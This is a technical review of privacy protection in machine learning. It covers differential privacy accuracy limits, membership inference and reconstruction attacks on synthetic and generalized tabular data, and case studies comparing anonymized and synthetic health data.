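Local differential privacy makes this trade-off exact. Let M be the phone's randomized procedure, and let a and b be two possible records, with "low risk" the correct answer for a and "high risk" for b. Local differential privacy with δ = 0, as Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, state it for a single query, requires for every set S of possible submissions that

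$$\Pr[M(b)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(a)\in S]$$

and the same with a and b exchanged. Let S be the submissions to which the model answers "high risk". Write p for the probability that b leads to this answer, which is correct, and q for the probability that a does, which is a mistake. If both records are equally likely, the model's accuracy is A = ½(p + 1 − q). Applying the requirement to S, and to all submissions outside S with the records exchanged, gives

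$$p \le e^{\varepsilon}q \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-q \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)$$

The left-hand sides add up to 2A and the right-hand sides to e^ε(2 − 2A). Therefore

$$A \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 0.1, the model can be right at most 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The ceiling is 73.1% at ε = 1 and 95.3% at ε = 3. For the patients who answer truthfully about smoking with probability 3/4, ε is ln 3 and the ceiling is 75%, so their answers are correct exactly as often as the ceiling allows.

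An attacker who wants to know whether the record was a or b faces the same limit as the model, because giving the two patients their correct answers requires telling them apart. Better training cannot get the model past this limit, because the derivation covers every model, including one with access to the correct answer for every possible record.

The ceiling applies to pairs of equally likely records with different correct answers, so it does not limit every accuracy figure a hospital might report. If 95% of patients are at low risk, a model that always outputs "low risk" is 95% accurate at any ε, but its output does not depend on the patient's record.

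A whole record needs more noise than the single-question example suggests. Tian and Tandon show that when a client perturbs separate parts of a record independently, the privacy losses add up. If a total ε of 1 is split evenly across ten yes-or-no answers, with ε = 0.1 for each, an answer would be truthful only 52.5% of the time. The losses also add up when a client submits the same record repeatedly with fresh noise, so five copies at ε = 1 each have a total ε of 5.

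Staab and colleagues rejected local noise at deployment in 2023 but accepted it with qualifications in 2025. The formula is compatible with both positions. At a small ε, the results are indeed nearly worthless. For the more favourable view, they cite work by Du and colleagues, in which the client runs the first part of a language model, adds noise to the intermediate result and sends it to the service, which runs the rest. On three language tasks, this came close to the accuracy of the same approach without noise. The ceiling allows such results when ε is large. At ε = 8, it is 99.97% for both the service and the attacker.

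Tian and Tandon propose a weaker guarantee that may suit predictions better, which hides a record only among records within a chosen distance. Suppose the phone perturbs ages so that any two within five years of each other satisfy the inequality at ε = 0.5. Someone who sees the perturbed age can then guess which of the two is the true one with at most 62.2% accuracy. Two ages 30 years apart are six such steps apart, so the guarantee between them weakens to ε = 3, and the limit rises to 95.3%. The model can therefore distinguish the young from the old while exact ages stay hard to determine, much as with age bands.

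Using a disguise other than differential privacy does not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues prove that if a model can predict many unrelated facts about people from the same disguised records, an attacker can use those predictions to tell two disguised records apart, even if both have the same correct answer to the question being asked. Their theorems do not imply that the attacker can always reconstruct the record.

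One disguise, InstaHide, blends each private training image with others and randomly flips the signs of pixel values. Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private originals from 5,000 images disguised this way.

They also point out an exception, a disguise that replaces each record with its correct answer. This gives perfect accuracy and hides every difference between people who share an answer. But the patient's phone could apply it only if it already had the answer.

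### Could the hospital send the model to the client?

If the hospital publishes the model f, each patient can compute f(x) on their own phone without sending x anywhere. The collector receives nothing, so the argument no longer applies.

Synthetic data can help a hospital distribute its model to patients. Once the model is distributed, attackers can study its parameters for traces of the original records. If the hospital trained the generator with differential privacy and trained f only on the generator's output, the privacy guarantee also covers f, because post-processing cannot weaken it. The hospital can then distribute the model with a known limit on what it reveals about past patients. It could also get this kind of guarantee without a generator, by training f directly with differential privacy.

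The new patient's protection comes from the local computation. If the hospital replaces f with a model trained on the original records, x still stays on the phone, and only the past patients lose protection. If it keeps the synthetic data but runs f on its own server, it receives x again. Encryption schemes that let a server compute on data it cannot read also keep x from the collector, regardless of how the hospital trained the model.

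Local computation requires every client to have a suitable device, which rules out paper forms, and requires the model's owner to give clients the model. If a hospital wants to act on the result, the patient must also send back the score, which may reveal part of x. Tian and Tandon note that attackers have reconstructed inputs from a model's outputs, and they propose adding noise to the output before the client releases it. The amount of noise depends on how much the output can change when the input changes. A result of only "high" or "low" carries at most one bit of information, far less than the full record, but it may well be the information the patient cares about most.

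### Could the hospital replace stored queries with synthetic ones?

The hospital may want to keep new patients' records to improve the model later. It could instead fit a generator to a month of queries, keep the synthetic output and delete the real records. A thief who breaks into the archive the following month would find no real patient records.

This benefits the new patients because, once the hospital fits a generator to their records, those records become the generator's original records, and a guarantee such as differential privacy can cover them. But the guarantee covers only what the hospital releases or keeps from then on. By that time, the patients have submitted exact values, the hospital has read them, and the cloud company has used them to compute the scores, so anyone listening at either point already has x.

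Real queries also remain exposed before synthetic records replace them, because the hospital has to store them until it has enough to train a generator. Shortening the wait leaves fewer records to train on, and Staab and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that generators overfit more when the training set is small, which increases the risk of membership inference and reconstruction. A hospital that has no use for old queries could protect its archive more simply by deleting them right after each prediction.

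### Could the hospital generalize first and synthesize afterwards?

The hospital could also apply g to the original records, fit the generator to the results and train f on synthetic rows with age bands. A new patient would then submit only an age band. This arrangement would protect new patients while still using synthetic data.

The protection comes from the input format. If the hospital skipped the generator and trained a model directly on the generalized records, new patients would still submit the same bands. If it skipped g instead, the generator would produce exact ages, and new patients would have to submit exact ages too. The hospital could also synthesize exact ages first and put them into bands before training, and new patients would fill in the same form.

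The arrangement works only if g has the four properties of a generalization for new records. Fitting a generator to an anonymized table is not enough if the anonymization suppressed entries or used cluster averages, because the generator will imitate those values and a new patient cannot produce them.

A hospital that already has a model trained on exact synthetic ages may not need to retrain it. Goldsteen and colleagues developed a procedure for existing models in which the client submits ranges and the system fills in a representative value for each group of similar records. In a simplified example, a patient ticks 30–39 and the model receives 35. The procedure uses a set of records labelled with the model's own predictions to choose the ranges, and these need not be the model's training records. In principle they could be synthetic, so choosing g would require no further access to real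 patients' data.

Staab and colleagues rate each technique separately, in its usual form, and in 2025 they say that different kinds of data minimization are often compatible. Their 2023 remark therefore does not apply to every system that contains synthetic data. A hospital can combine the methods, using the generator to limit what the cloud company learns about past patients and the age bands to limit what anyone learns about the next patient.

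## Attack experiments on released synthetic and generalized data

A hospital that releases synthetic records wants to protect its past patients. Researchers test that protection by attacking the release, usually with membership inference. In most of these experiments, people with unusual records are the most exposed. Generalized tables have their own weaknesses.

### How a membership inference experiment works

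*Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) sets up the experiment as a game. The researchers choose a target record and draw 999 other records from a large population. They toss a coin to decide whether to add the target or another person's record. They then fit a generator to the 1,000 records, draw a synthetic table from it and give the table to the attacker, who guesses whether the target was included. They repeat this many times for each target.

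The attacker first uses a separate set of similar records to fit many generators, called shadow models, half of them with the target and half without. The attacker draws synthetic tables from each generator and reduces every table to a list of numbers, such as column averages, category counts or correlations. The attacker then trains a classifier on these lists to distinguish tables made with the target from tables made without it, and applies the classifier to the hospital's table.

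Two rates describe the result. The true-positive rate is how often the attacker answers "in" when the target was in the data, and the false-positive rate is how often the attacker answers "in" when it was not. Stadler and colleagues call the difference between them the attacker's advantage:

$$\text{Adv} = \Pr[\text{“in”} \mid \text{target in}] - \Pr[\text{“in”} \mid \text{target out}]$$

An attacker who holds the original table can look the target up, so their advantage is 1. Publishing synthetic data instead gives a privacy gain of 1 − Adv, where Adv is the attacker's advantage with the synthetic table. A gain of 1 means that the synthetic table doesn't help this attacker, and a gain of 0 means that it protects the target no better than if the hospital had published the real record.

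More recent studies report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate because averages understate the risk, as *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) points out. Suppose an attacker considers 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 25% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 25 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so its accusations are hardly believable. An attack that finds 13% of the members but flags 0.1% of the others makes 13 correct accusations and about 10 wrong ones, so it does more harm to the members it finds.

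The attacker's access matters as much as the score. A white-box attacker has the generator, including its parameters. The term "black-box" covers any attacker without the generator, from someone who sees one published table to someone who can query a system without limit.

### Unusual patients in a synthetic table

The attacker in Stadler and colleagues' experiments saw a single synthetic table and could not query the generator, but knew the training algorithm and the size of the tables. It also had 10,000 reference records from the same population. The researchers used two public datasets, one of hospital stays in Texas and one of US census records. They tested three generators without differential privacy: one that samples every column independently, a Bayesian network and CTGAN. From each dataset they picked five records at random and five outliers, such as patients with very high charges.

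The random targets had gains close to 1, but the outliers had much lower gains. When the attacker used simple summary statistics, four of the five Texas outliers had average gains below 0.8 with all three generators. With CTGAN, three were below 0.3 and one was below 0.005, which is practically no protection.

It was also hard to predict who would be exposed. On the census data, the generator with independent columns gave every target a gain of at least 0.64 against an attacker who used summary statistics. When the attacker used correlations instead, the lowest gain dropped below 0.32, and a different person was the most exposed. This generator does not model correlations, but its output still contained some of them.

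Rare records are more exposed because no other record in the data leaves the same traces. If the hospital removes one of 200 similar patient records, the generator learns almost the same thing from the other 199. But removing the patient with the highest bill shrinks the range of the billing column, and removing the only patient with a certain diagnosis eliminates that category.

A version of this attack that uses much more computation gives similar results, with one important exception. In *ReMIA* (2026), Scassola, Coser and Saccani, who work for the synthetic data software company Aindo, fitted each generator 1,200 times per attack. They compared the most unusual record in a dataset with one of median unusualness. As before, the training sets had 1,000 records, and the attacker had reference data and the training algorithm. The scores below, for census data, are the probability that the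 attack ranks a synthetic table made with the target record above one made without it, so guessing gives 50%.

| Generator | Most unusual record | Median record |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| SynthPop, which generates one column after another | 79.0% | 66.9% |
| CTGAN | 59.2% | 54.2% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 80.3% | 66.0% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 51.1% | 50.4% |

The Bayesian network exposed the median record almost as much as the most unusual one, so ordinary records are not guaranteed to be safe. Across three datasets, the attack detected a risk to the most unusual record in 19 of 21 combinations of dataset and generator, and to the median record in 9 of 21.

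### Attacks on a model trained on synthetic data

The hospital in the running example sends its synthetic records to a cloud company instead of publishing them. The company trains a model on them, and outsiders can only query that model. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) tests an attacker with this kind of access. The experiments used small photographs rather than tables, and the model had to name what each photograph shows.

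To imitate the most vulnerable people, they gave 500 training photographs the wrong label. A model can predict that label only by memorizing the photograph. For each method they trained 32 models and included each of the 500 photographs in the training data of 16 of them. The last column shows how many of these photographs the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Model accuracy | True-positive rate |
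|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, no protection | 94.78% | 100% |
| A selected subset of the real photographs | 92.57% | 72.94% |
| Synthetic images derived from a model trained on real ones | 92.09% | 43.38% |
| Variants of the real photographs from a diffusion model | 82.64% | 12.65% |
| A small synthetic set, distilled from the real photographs starting from unrelated images | 80.42% | 0.18% |
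| Real photographs with DP-SGD, stronger privacy | 83.26% | 0.40% |
| Real photographs with DP-SGD, weaker privacy | 90.36% | 9.31% |

The third method shows how information can pass through images that look nothing like the originals. A teacher model learns from the real photographs. A generator then makes images tailored to the teacher, and a second model learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on them. Some of these images trigger what the teacher memorized from a mislabelled photograph, and the second model learns the same mistake. One such image had a visual similarity score of 0.17 with the private photograph, but the teacher's outputs for the two were almost identical.

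A low attack score can be misleading too. When one version of distillation started the synthetic set from real photographs, the attack identified only 1.51% of the targets, although the finished images still visibly resembled the private ones. In the diffusion experiment, the attack did little better than chance when Zhao and Zhang generated images from text descriptions instead of from the real photographs. But the mislabelled photographs are a weaker test of that procedure, because it does not carry over their wrong labels.

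Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the methods offers a better tradeoff than DP-SGD, which adds noise while training on the real data. The rates apply to deliberately extreme cases. In a preliminary experiment with randomly chosen real photographs, the attack found 33% of the most vulnerable photographs but only 5% on average.

### Diffusion models for tables

Most early attacks on synthetic tables targeted older generators. In 2025 the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, held a competition to attack diffusion models, which now produce some of the most realistic synthetic tables. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 submissions from 71 participants.

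The organizers trained the generators on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Participants received 30 practice models with the correct answers, then had to sort transactions for 20 new models into members, which were in the training data, and non-members. Half of the transactions were members. In the black-box tracks participants saw the synthetic output, and in the white-box tracks they also had the model. Some tracks used generators for the transaction table alone, while others used generators for several linked tables, such as accounts and loans. The score was the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10%, so random guessing would score 10%.

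| Access | One table | Linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 46% | 35% |
| Black-box | 25% | 23% |

The same team won all four tracks. Its white-box attack adds known noise to a transaction and has the model estimate that noise. The estimates tend to be more accurate for transactions in the model's training data. The attack repeats this with different amounts of noise and trains a classifier to recognize training transactions from the pattern of errors. Without access to the model, the team could train its own diffusion model on the synthetic table and measure that model's errors instead.

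These rates are averages over transactions, not worst cases, so they are not comparable with Zhao and Zhang's. They also apply to single transactions, and an attacker interested in one client has many chances, since the full dataset has about a million transactions from 5,300 clients, or nearly 200 per client. Most teams attacked TabDDPM, and few attacked TabSyn, which runs its diffusion in a latent space. Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether TabSyn is safer or has only received less attention.

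The attacks do not need the ideal conditions that attackers had in the competition. Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, reran the winning attack on the bank data and on the records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. Using just one shadow model lowered the white-box attack's true-positive rate by less than three percentage points. The attack also remained effective when the attacker practised on bank data from other accounts or a later period, or on data with half of the features replaced by random values. It was less robust to some wrong guesses about the generator; for example, it failed on the diabetes data when the attacker's shadow models were too small.

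In the same experiments, longer training increased the leakage, and larger training sets reduced it considerably. Releasing more synthetic rows helped the black-box attacker, especially when the generator had learned from few records. A hospital therefore takes a greater risk if it releases ten synthetic rows per patient than if it releases one.

Linked tables contain more information about each person, but they did not help the attackers in the competition. In February, *Finding Connections* (2026) noted that existing attacks had not exploited the links. In May, *FERMI* (Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack that does exploit them. The attacker has complete linked records for other people, perhaps from a breach at a similar hospital, but only one row about the target. The attacker uses the other people's records to learn how the model's errors on a single row relate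 to the more revealing errors on a row joined with its linked records, then uses this relationship to estimate the more revealing errors for the target. Compared with attacks on a single table, this raised the true-positive rate at 10% false positives by up to 53% with white-box access and up to 22% with black-box access.

### Why similarity tests miss these leaks

Scassola and colleagues tested 33 combinations of dataset and generator. The usual test, which measures the distance from synthetic rows to the closest original records, flagged 3 of them, far fewer than the attack on unusual records did. A synthetic table can pass the distance test even when an attack on it succeeds.

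The tests summarize a whole table. A common version compares the fifth percentile of the distances with that of held-back real records. A synthetic table of 10,000 rows could contain 400 near-copies of real patients' records and still pass if the other 9,600 rows were far enough from the real records.

Synthetic data can also leak information about a target without containing any row close to the target's. If one patient's very large bill widens the range of a column, the synthetic bills may spread over that wider range without any of them matching the patient's. A white-box attack uses the model's errors as evidence instead of the synthetic table.

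Finally, the distance test does not respond to how much data the hospital releases. Every new row comes from the same distribution, so the proportion of suspiciously close rows stays about the same while the attacker gets more rows to learn from. Zamanlooy and colleagues observed this with the diffusion model TabDiff, whose distance score stayed near its ideal value in almost every experiment, however much the attack's success changed. With another diffusion model, ClavaDDPM, the score often rose and fell with the leakage. A hospital that sees a good score therefore cannot tell whether the score reflects the leakage.

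The scores themselves can also leak information. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, attacked systems that report similarity scores to their users. Suppose a user submits a table of 1,000 invented rows and learns that none is identical to an original record. The user then replaces one row with a guess about a particular patient, and the share of identical rows rises to 0.1%. Because the score contains no noise, the user can be certain that the guess was correct.

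The full attack, ReconSyn, reconstructs records that the attacker did not already know. The attacker can draw samples from one fitted generator and obtain the similarity scores, but cannot see the generator's parameters. In the first phase, the attacker collects original records that the generator happens to reproduce. In the second, the attacker searches for more, starting from those. Across five generators and five datasets, ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the original data, with no false reconstructions. All the synthetic tables it used had passed the tests.

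Differential privacy in the generator did not stop the attack, because the scores still came directly from the original records. Adding noise to the scores would use up some of the privacy budget each time, so users could no longer generate unlimited data. Removing synthetic rows that were too similar to real ones did not work either, because in a two-dimensional example it left holes that showed where the real records were.

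ReconSyn needs a system that answers repeated requests for scores, so its result does not show that someone can reconstruct 78% of the outliers from one published table.

A synthetic row can also be close to a real record without revealing that the record was in the training data. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025), the attacker sees only synthetic samples, groups them into clusters and takes the most central row of each as a guess at a real record. Many of these rows were close to real records, but the researchers trained every generator on the whole dataset, which left no held-back records for comparison. A good generator would also produce rows close to typical patients it had never seen, so the experiment measures resemblance and cannot establish that anyone's membership leaked. The paper's summary also contradicts its detailed results. According to the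 summary, fewer than 10% of the central rows from the private generators were within a distance of 0.1 of a real record, but in the detailed results for PrivBayes on census data, at least 90% were within about 0.05.

### What differential privacy changes and what it costs

Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. At ε = 0.1, the attacker's advantage is at most e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105, so everyone, including outliers, should have a privacy gain of at least 0.89. But when Stadler and colleagues tested existing software for PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at this setting, two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1.

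The mathematics was sound, but the software did not implement it correctly. Both programs require the range of each numerical column and the possible values of each categorical one. For convenience, they read these from the original records without adding noise, so a patient with an extreme bill or a unique category was still visible. After Stadler and colleagues corrected the programs, most outliers received the promised protection. A few still received less, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

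A larger ε can also work well against known attacks. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker to become more than 99.99% certain of someone's membership. Yet in Scassola and colleagues' tests, PrivBayes at ε = 10 reduced the attack on the most unusual census record to 51.1%, close to guessing. At ε = 1,000, the attack reached 80.3%. The result at ε = 10 is encouraging, but it comes from only one type of attack.

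The protection reduces the quality of the data. Stadler and colleagues trained models to sort patients into five categories by risk of dying, and tested them on real records from the following year. With 1,000 training records, accuracy was 72.2% for real data, 68.0% for the Bayesian network without noise and 62.0% for its private version, PrivBayes, at ε = 10. With 5,000 records, the Bayesian network reached 68.9% and PrivBayes 68.4%, a gap of only 0.5 percentage points. The gap shrank as expected, because the same amount of noise matters less in a larger dataset.

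Simple statistics lost more accuracy. The real average for one type of hospital charge was between 9,000 and 11,000, but in the Bayesian network's synthetic data it was between 218,000 and 232,000. Most of this error arose because the researchers took the column ranges from other data to avoid the leak in the original software. With exact ranges, the average error fell from 215,000 to 9,000 without noise, and from 621,000 to 34,000 for PrivBayes at ε = 10. But three of the five outliers then had privacy gains of at most 0.35, whatever the value of ε. A hospital with an unusual dataset may have no other source for its ranges, so it would have to choose between large errors and weak protection for outliers.

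Scassola and colleagues likewise found that every generator without a significant measured risk produced poor data. They also found that some generators balanced privacy and realism better than adding noise to the real records did. They present this as a disagreement with Stadler and colleagues, but the two groups compared synthesis with different alternatives, so the results do not settle whether synthesis is better than generalization.

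### Attacks on generalized data

Stadler and colleagues compared their generators with a procedure that NHS England had described for its own data. This procedure merges categories, makes dates and places coarser, deletes rows with rare categories, caps extreme numbers and enforces k-anonymity (here k = 10) for selected demographic columns. The attacker first looks for a unique row that matches the target and, if there is none, uses a classifier, as with synthetic data.

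Of the five Texas outliers, two had gains of at least 0.8 against every attack, because the procedure was likely to delete their rows. The other three had gains of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. These results do not violate k-anonymity, which limits the chance of picking out the right row by its quasi-identifiers but does not guarantee protection against membership inference.

The Bayesian network protected those three outliers better, with privacy gains of at least 0.48, but it reduced another outlier's gain from 1.0 to 0.62. It was also much better at hiding how long patients had stayed in hospital from an attacker who knew the rest of their record. In that attack, generalization gave three of the five outliers gains of at most 0.2, while synthetic data protected all five almost perfectly. Generalization kept the data more useful, and death risk predictions were 70.5% accurate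 with 1,000 records. Its effects were also easier to foresee, because a hospital can see which rows it has deleted but has to run attacks to find out which patients a generator exposes.

Attackers can also try to undo the generalization. In 2022 Cohen introduced downcoding, which works when the software coarsens each record no more than k-anonymity requires and the attacker knows the possible levels of coarsening. In a simplified example with k = 2, two patients form a group with the same age band and postcode, and the software has replaced both answers about smoking with "yes or no". If both had smoked, or neither had, the software could have left the answers unchanged. The attacker can therefore conclude that exactly one of them smokes, and anyone who knows one patient's answer can work out the other's.

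Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that practical software rarely generalizes this sparingly, and they also propose changing the definition of k-anonymity. Their probabilistic k-anonymity requires that an intruder who knows the released data, the method and any outside dataset have at most a 1/k chance of correctly linking a person to a record. This replaces the requirement that each combination of values occur k times. A method fails the new definition if downcoding raises the intruder's chance above 1/k. One method that can meet it forms groups of at least k similar records and randomly shuffles the quasi-identifiers within each group.

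This resistance follows from the definition, not from an experiment. The publisher still has to show that a particular method meets the definition, even against outside data the publisher has never seen. The definition also limits only the linking of people to records, so if everybody in a group has the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that a person is in the group can learn that person's diagnosis.

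*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, November 2026) reports a large test with real people. European law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with competing search engines, and in July 2026 the European Commission specified how Alphabet must anonymize the data. Alphabet must remove user and device identifiers and reduce timestamps to the day. It must also delete queries with names or other terms that too few people have searched for, and replace locations with larger regions. At most three related queries by one user stay together.

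The researchers acted as motivated intruders, competent people who use public information but have no inside knowledge. They had a sample of the anonymized searches. They identified 98,501 named people in six countries from sources such as conference programmes and sports results, built a profile of each person and looked for searches that fitted it. Google's staff then checked the suspected matches and found that the researchers had correctly re-identified about 93 people, or 0.094% of their targets. On average, each match took three hours and cost €105.

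The researchers had set 0.47% as the limit for an insignificant risk, so the dataset passed overall, although one region exceeded the limit. Some alternative calculations also put the risk above the limit, for example when they counted every uncertain match as correct. In setting the limit, the researchers also considered that recipients must keep the data in a separate environment and may not try to identify anyone. The same result would be harder to accept for a table that anyone could download.

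The test did not cover what someone could infer about a person without finding that person's searches, or the risk to people who appear in somebody else's queries, whom the Commission's measures do not aim to protect. Its results also rest on the assumption that the software for detecting names works well. Some people may be easy to find despite the low average. Alphabet's own team had reported identifying several people in under two hours in data prepared under an earlier draft of the rules. The Commission questioned how realistic that exercise was but also tightened the rules, for instance by raising the minimum number of users in a metadata group from 50 to 1,000.

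The 0.094% figure is not comparable to the rates for synthetic data, because these intruders had to connect a named person with particular searches, which is much harder than showing that someone's record was in a dataset. Membership in a dataset of Google searches would reveal very little, since almost everyone uses Google.

### The experiment applied to a new patient

These experiments can show that a generator leaks private information, but they cannot prove that it is safe, because their results hold only for the records and settings that the researchers tried.

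The experiment does not measure the risk to a patient who submits a record after the hospital has built its model. The coin toss decides whether the target's record goes into the original data. The new patient's record never does, so both outcomes of the toss lead to the same data, generator and distribution of synthetic tables. The attacker's advantage is therefore exactly zero and the privacy gain is exactly 1. This would be true even if the generator published every original record unchanged.

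That perfect score does not measure the risk to the exact age and blood pressure that the patient has just typed into the hospital's form. To measure that risk, an experiment has to give the attacker the patient's submission and count how many of the original values the attacker recovers.

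## Case studies that apply both methods to the same data

The most direct evidence for an organization deciding whether to release anonymized or synthetic data comes from researchers who produced both from the same records and compared the results. Their rankings conflict, partly because they measured different things.

### A drug-safety study repeated on protected data

The most detailed comparison is by Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues (2026), in *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data*. They tried to reproduce a published study of patients with blood clots in their veins who took both an antiplatelet drug and an anticoagulant. That study compared newer anticoagulants with the older vitamin K antagonists and found no significant difference in deaths or major bleeding. The dataset, from German health insurers, had 39 attributes and one row for each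 of 1,727 patients.

The researchers used the program ARX to make two anonymized versions of the data. Both satisfy 2-anonymity and t-closeness with t = 0.5. The broad version protects every attribute, in case an intruder knows any of them. The targeted version protects only the 16 attributes that privacy researchers had rated as identifying or sensitive. A third version is synthetic and was made with MOSTLY AI's software on its default settings.

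At least one author works for MOSTLY AI and another, Fabian Prasser, develops ARX, so people with a stake in each tool took part.

| | Original | Broad anonymization | Targeted anonymization | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,727 | 1,099 | 1,333 | 1,727 |
| Deaths | 63 | 22 | 31 | 64 |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | 1.26 (0.69–2.31) | 2.20 (0.51–9.52) | 2.05 (0.78–5.36) | 1.09 (0.61–1.92) |
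| Major bleeds | 48 | 3 | 19 | 40 |
| Hazard ratio for bleeding (95% interval) | 1.23 (0.64–2.38) | Not calculable | 1.49 (0.49–4.51) | 2.15 (0.90–5.15) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast an event occurs in two groups. The original value of 1.26 means that patients on the newer drugs died at a 26% higher rate than the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the versions shows a significant difference, which agrees with the published study. But this agreement is easy to reach, because losing data widens an interval and makes it more likely to include 1.

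The two methods distorted the results differently. ARX deleted many records, and with them more than half of the deaths and bleeds, so the intervals became much wider. The broad version contained no bleeds among patients on the older drugs, which made it impossible to calculate a ratio. The generator roughly preserved the number of events but put some in the wrong group. Among patients on the older drugs, it produced 6 bleeds instead of 12, and the unadjusted ratio between the groups' bleeding rates rose from 1.2 to 2.1.

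An analyst can see from the wide intervals in the anonymized table that information is missing. Errors are harder to notice in the synthetic table, where the interval for deaths is slightly narrower than the original interval even though the estimate has moved.

General measures of similarity did not predict these problems. By one measure, 98% of the synthetic rows lay within the range of the real data, and correlations between attributes differed from the originals by only 0.027 on average. But the synthetic rows covered just 44% of the variety among the real patients, compared with 86% for the targeted version. Halilovic and colleagues advise caution with the measures of range and variety because they were designed for generators. They conclude that for small datasets with many attributes, researchers should take clinical evidence from the original records and use protected versions to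 develop methods or check whether a study is feasible.

### What attackers could learn from each version

To measure privacy, Halilovic and colleagues used Anonymeter, a program that runs each attack twice. It first targets people whose records went into the release, then people whose records the researchers held back. If the attack succeeds at the rates r₁ and r₀, the risk is

$$R = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{1 - r_0}$$

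A score of 0 means the attack works no better on people in the data than on people outside it. For membership inference, the researchers used shadow models instead, and the score is the attacker's advantage. The table gives the results for an attacker who may know any attribute.

| Attack | Original | Broad anonymization | Targeted anonymization | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
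| Singling out by one attribute | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Singling out by several attributes | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Attribute inference, average | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Membership, ten outliers | 0.36 | below 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Membership, ten typical patients | 0.06 | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

All three versions were much safer than the original. The highest score for a protected version, 0.21, comes from an attacker who looks for a unique or extreme value in the synthetic table and guesses that exactly one real patient fits it. This guess was right 23.5% of the time for patients in the data and 3.7% for others. The only weakness of the synthetic data that Halilovic and colleagues mention in their discussion is singling out by several attributes, which scored less than half as high.

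The targeted version had a different weakness, which was that it left high blood pressure unprotected. Its attribute inference score for high blood pressure was 0.46, higher than its average across attributes. This score makes the leak look larger than it was. The attack was right for 96.0% of patients in the data and 92.6% of those outside it, and the formula divides this gap of 3.4 points by the 7.4 points between 92.6% and 100%. When the attacker knew only the attributes that the privacy researchers had expected, no attribute inference score exceeded 0.07. The protection therefore depends on how well the publisher predicts what intruders know.

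The membership scores are probably too low. The attack scored only 0.36 for outliers even on the original table, where anyone who held the table could look the person up. It used only the distribution of each column separately, so a stronger attack might score higher on the protected versions too.

### Anonymizing first and synthesizing afterwards

Johann and colleagues also tested the two methods in sequence, fitting a generator to heart-failure records that ARX had already made 2-anonymous. To judge the results, they calculated two established risk scores, BioHF and MAGGIC, which use values such as age, heart function and medication to estimate a patient's chance of dying. They had complete data to calculate BioHF for 1,326 patients and MAGGIC for 890.

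For BioHF, the distribution of one-year death risks did not change significantly after anonymization alone or synthesis alone. It did change significantly when both were applied, but the average moved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The differences for MAGGIC were similarly small. This is a less demanding test than the drug-safety study, because a distribution over hundreds of patients is much more stable than a ratio that depends on a dozen bleeds.

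The researchers measured privacy with Anonymeter as well:

| Attack | Anonymized | Synthetic | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linkage | 0.06–0.08 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01 |
| Singling out by several attributes | 0.01–0.02 | 0.13 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Attribute inference | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.01–0.02 |

Each method protected less well where the other protected better, and combining them kept the risk low throughout. An ISO standard that Johann and colleagues cite recommends an average risk of at most 0.1 for non-public data that are unlikely to be attacked. The combination meets this limit on every score, while synthesis alone exceeds it on one.

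Another test measured the share of protected rows that lay closer to the records used to make them than to held-back records. Without copying, this share should be about 50%. It was 50–51% for the synthetic rows, 58–59% for the combination of the two methods and 62–71% for the anonymized rows. The last figure is unsurprising because an anonymized row is an altered version of a real one. Distance tests like this are also a poor guide to leaks.

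Johann and colleagues write that the combined data also inherit the guarantee of k-anonymity, but this is true only in a loose sense. The generator learned from a table in which every combination of values occurred at least twice, but a combination in the rows it generates may occur only once.

### Two opposite results on accuracy

Two research groups have reached opposite conclusions about how well a model predicts after training on protected data, which is the most relevant question for the hospital in the running example.

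In *Energy cost and machine learning accuracy impact of k-anonymisation and synthetic data*, de Reus, Oprescu and van Elsen (2023) trained models to predict income from 48,842 US census records and grades from the records of 649 Portuguese students. They k-anonymized each dataset with ARX, made a synthetic version with a Bayesian network, without differential privacy, and trained three kinds of model on each version. Models trained on the anonymized data were more accurate than those trained on the synthetic data in every case.

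Anonymization also used less energy than synthesis, about 1,010 joules compared with 3,860 for the census records, and the ratio was similar for the student records. Models then needed less energy to train on the anonymized data, probably because so many values were missing. At this scale the difference hardly matters, since 3,860 joules would power a ten-watt lamp for about six minutes and a publisher has to protect the data only once.

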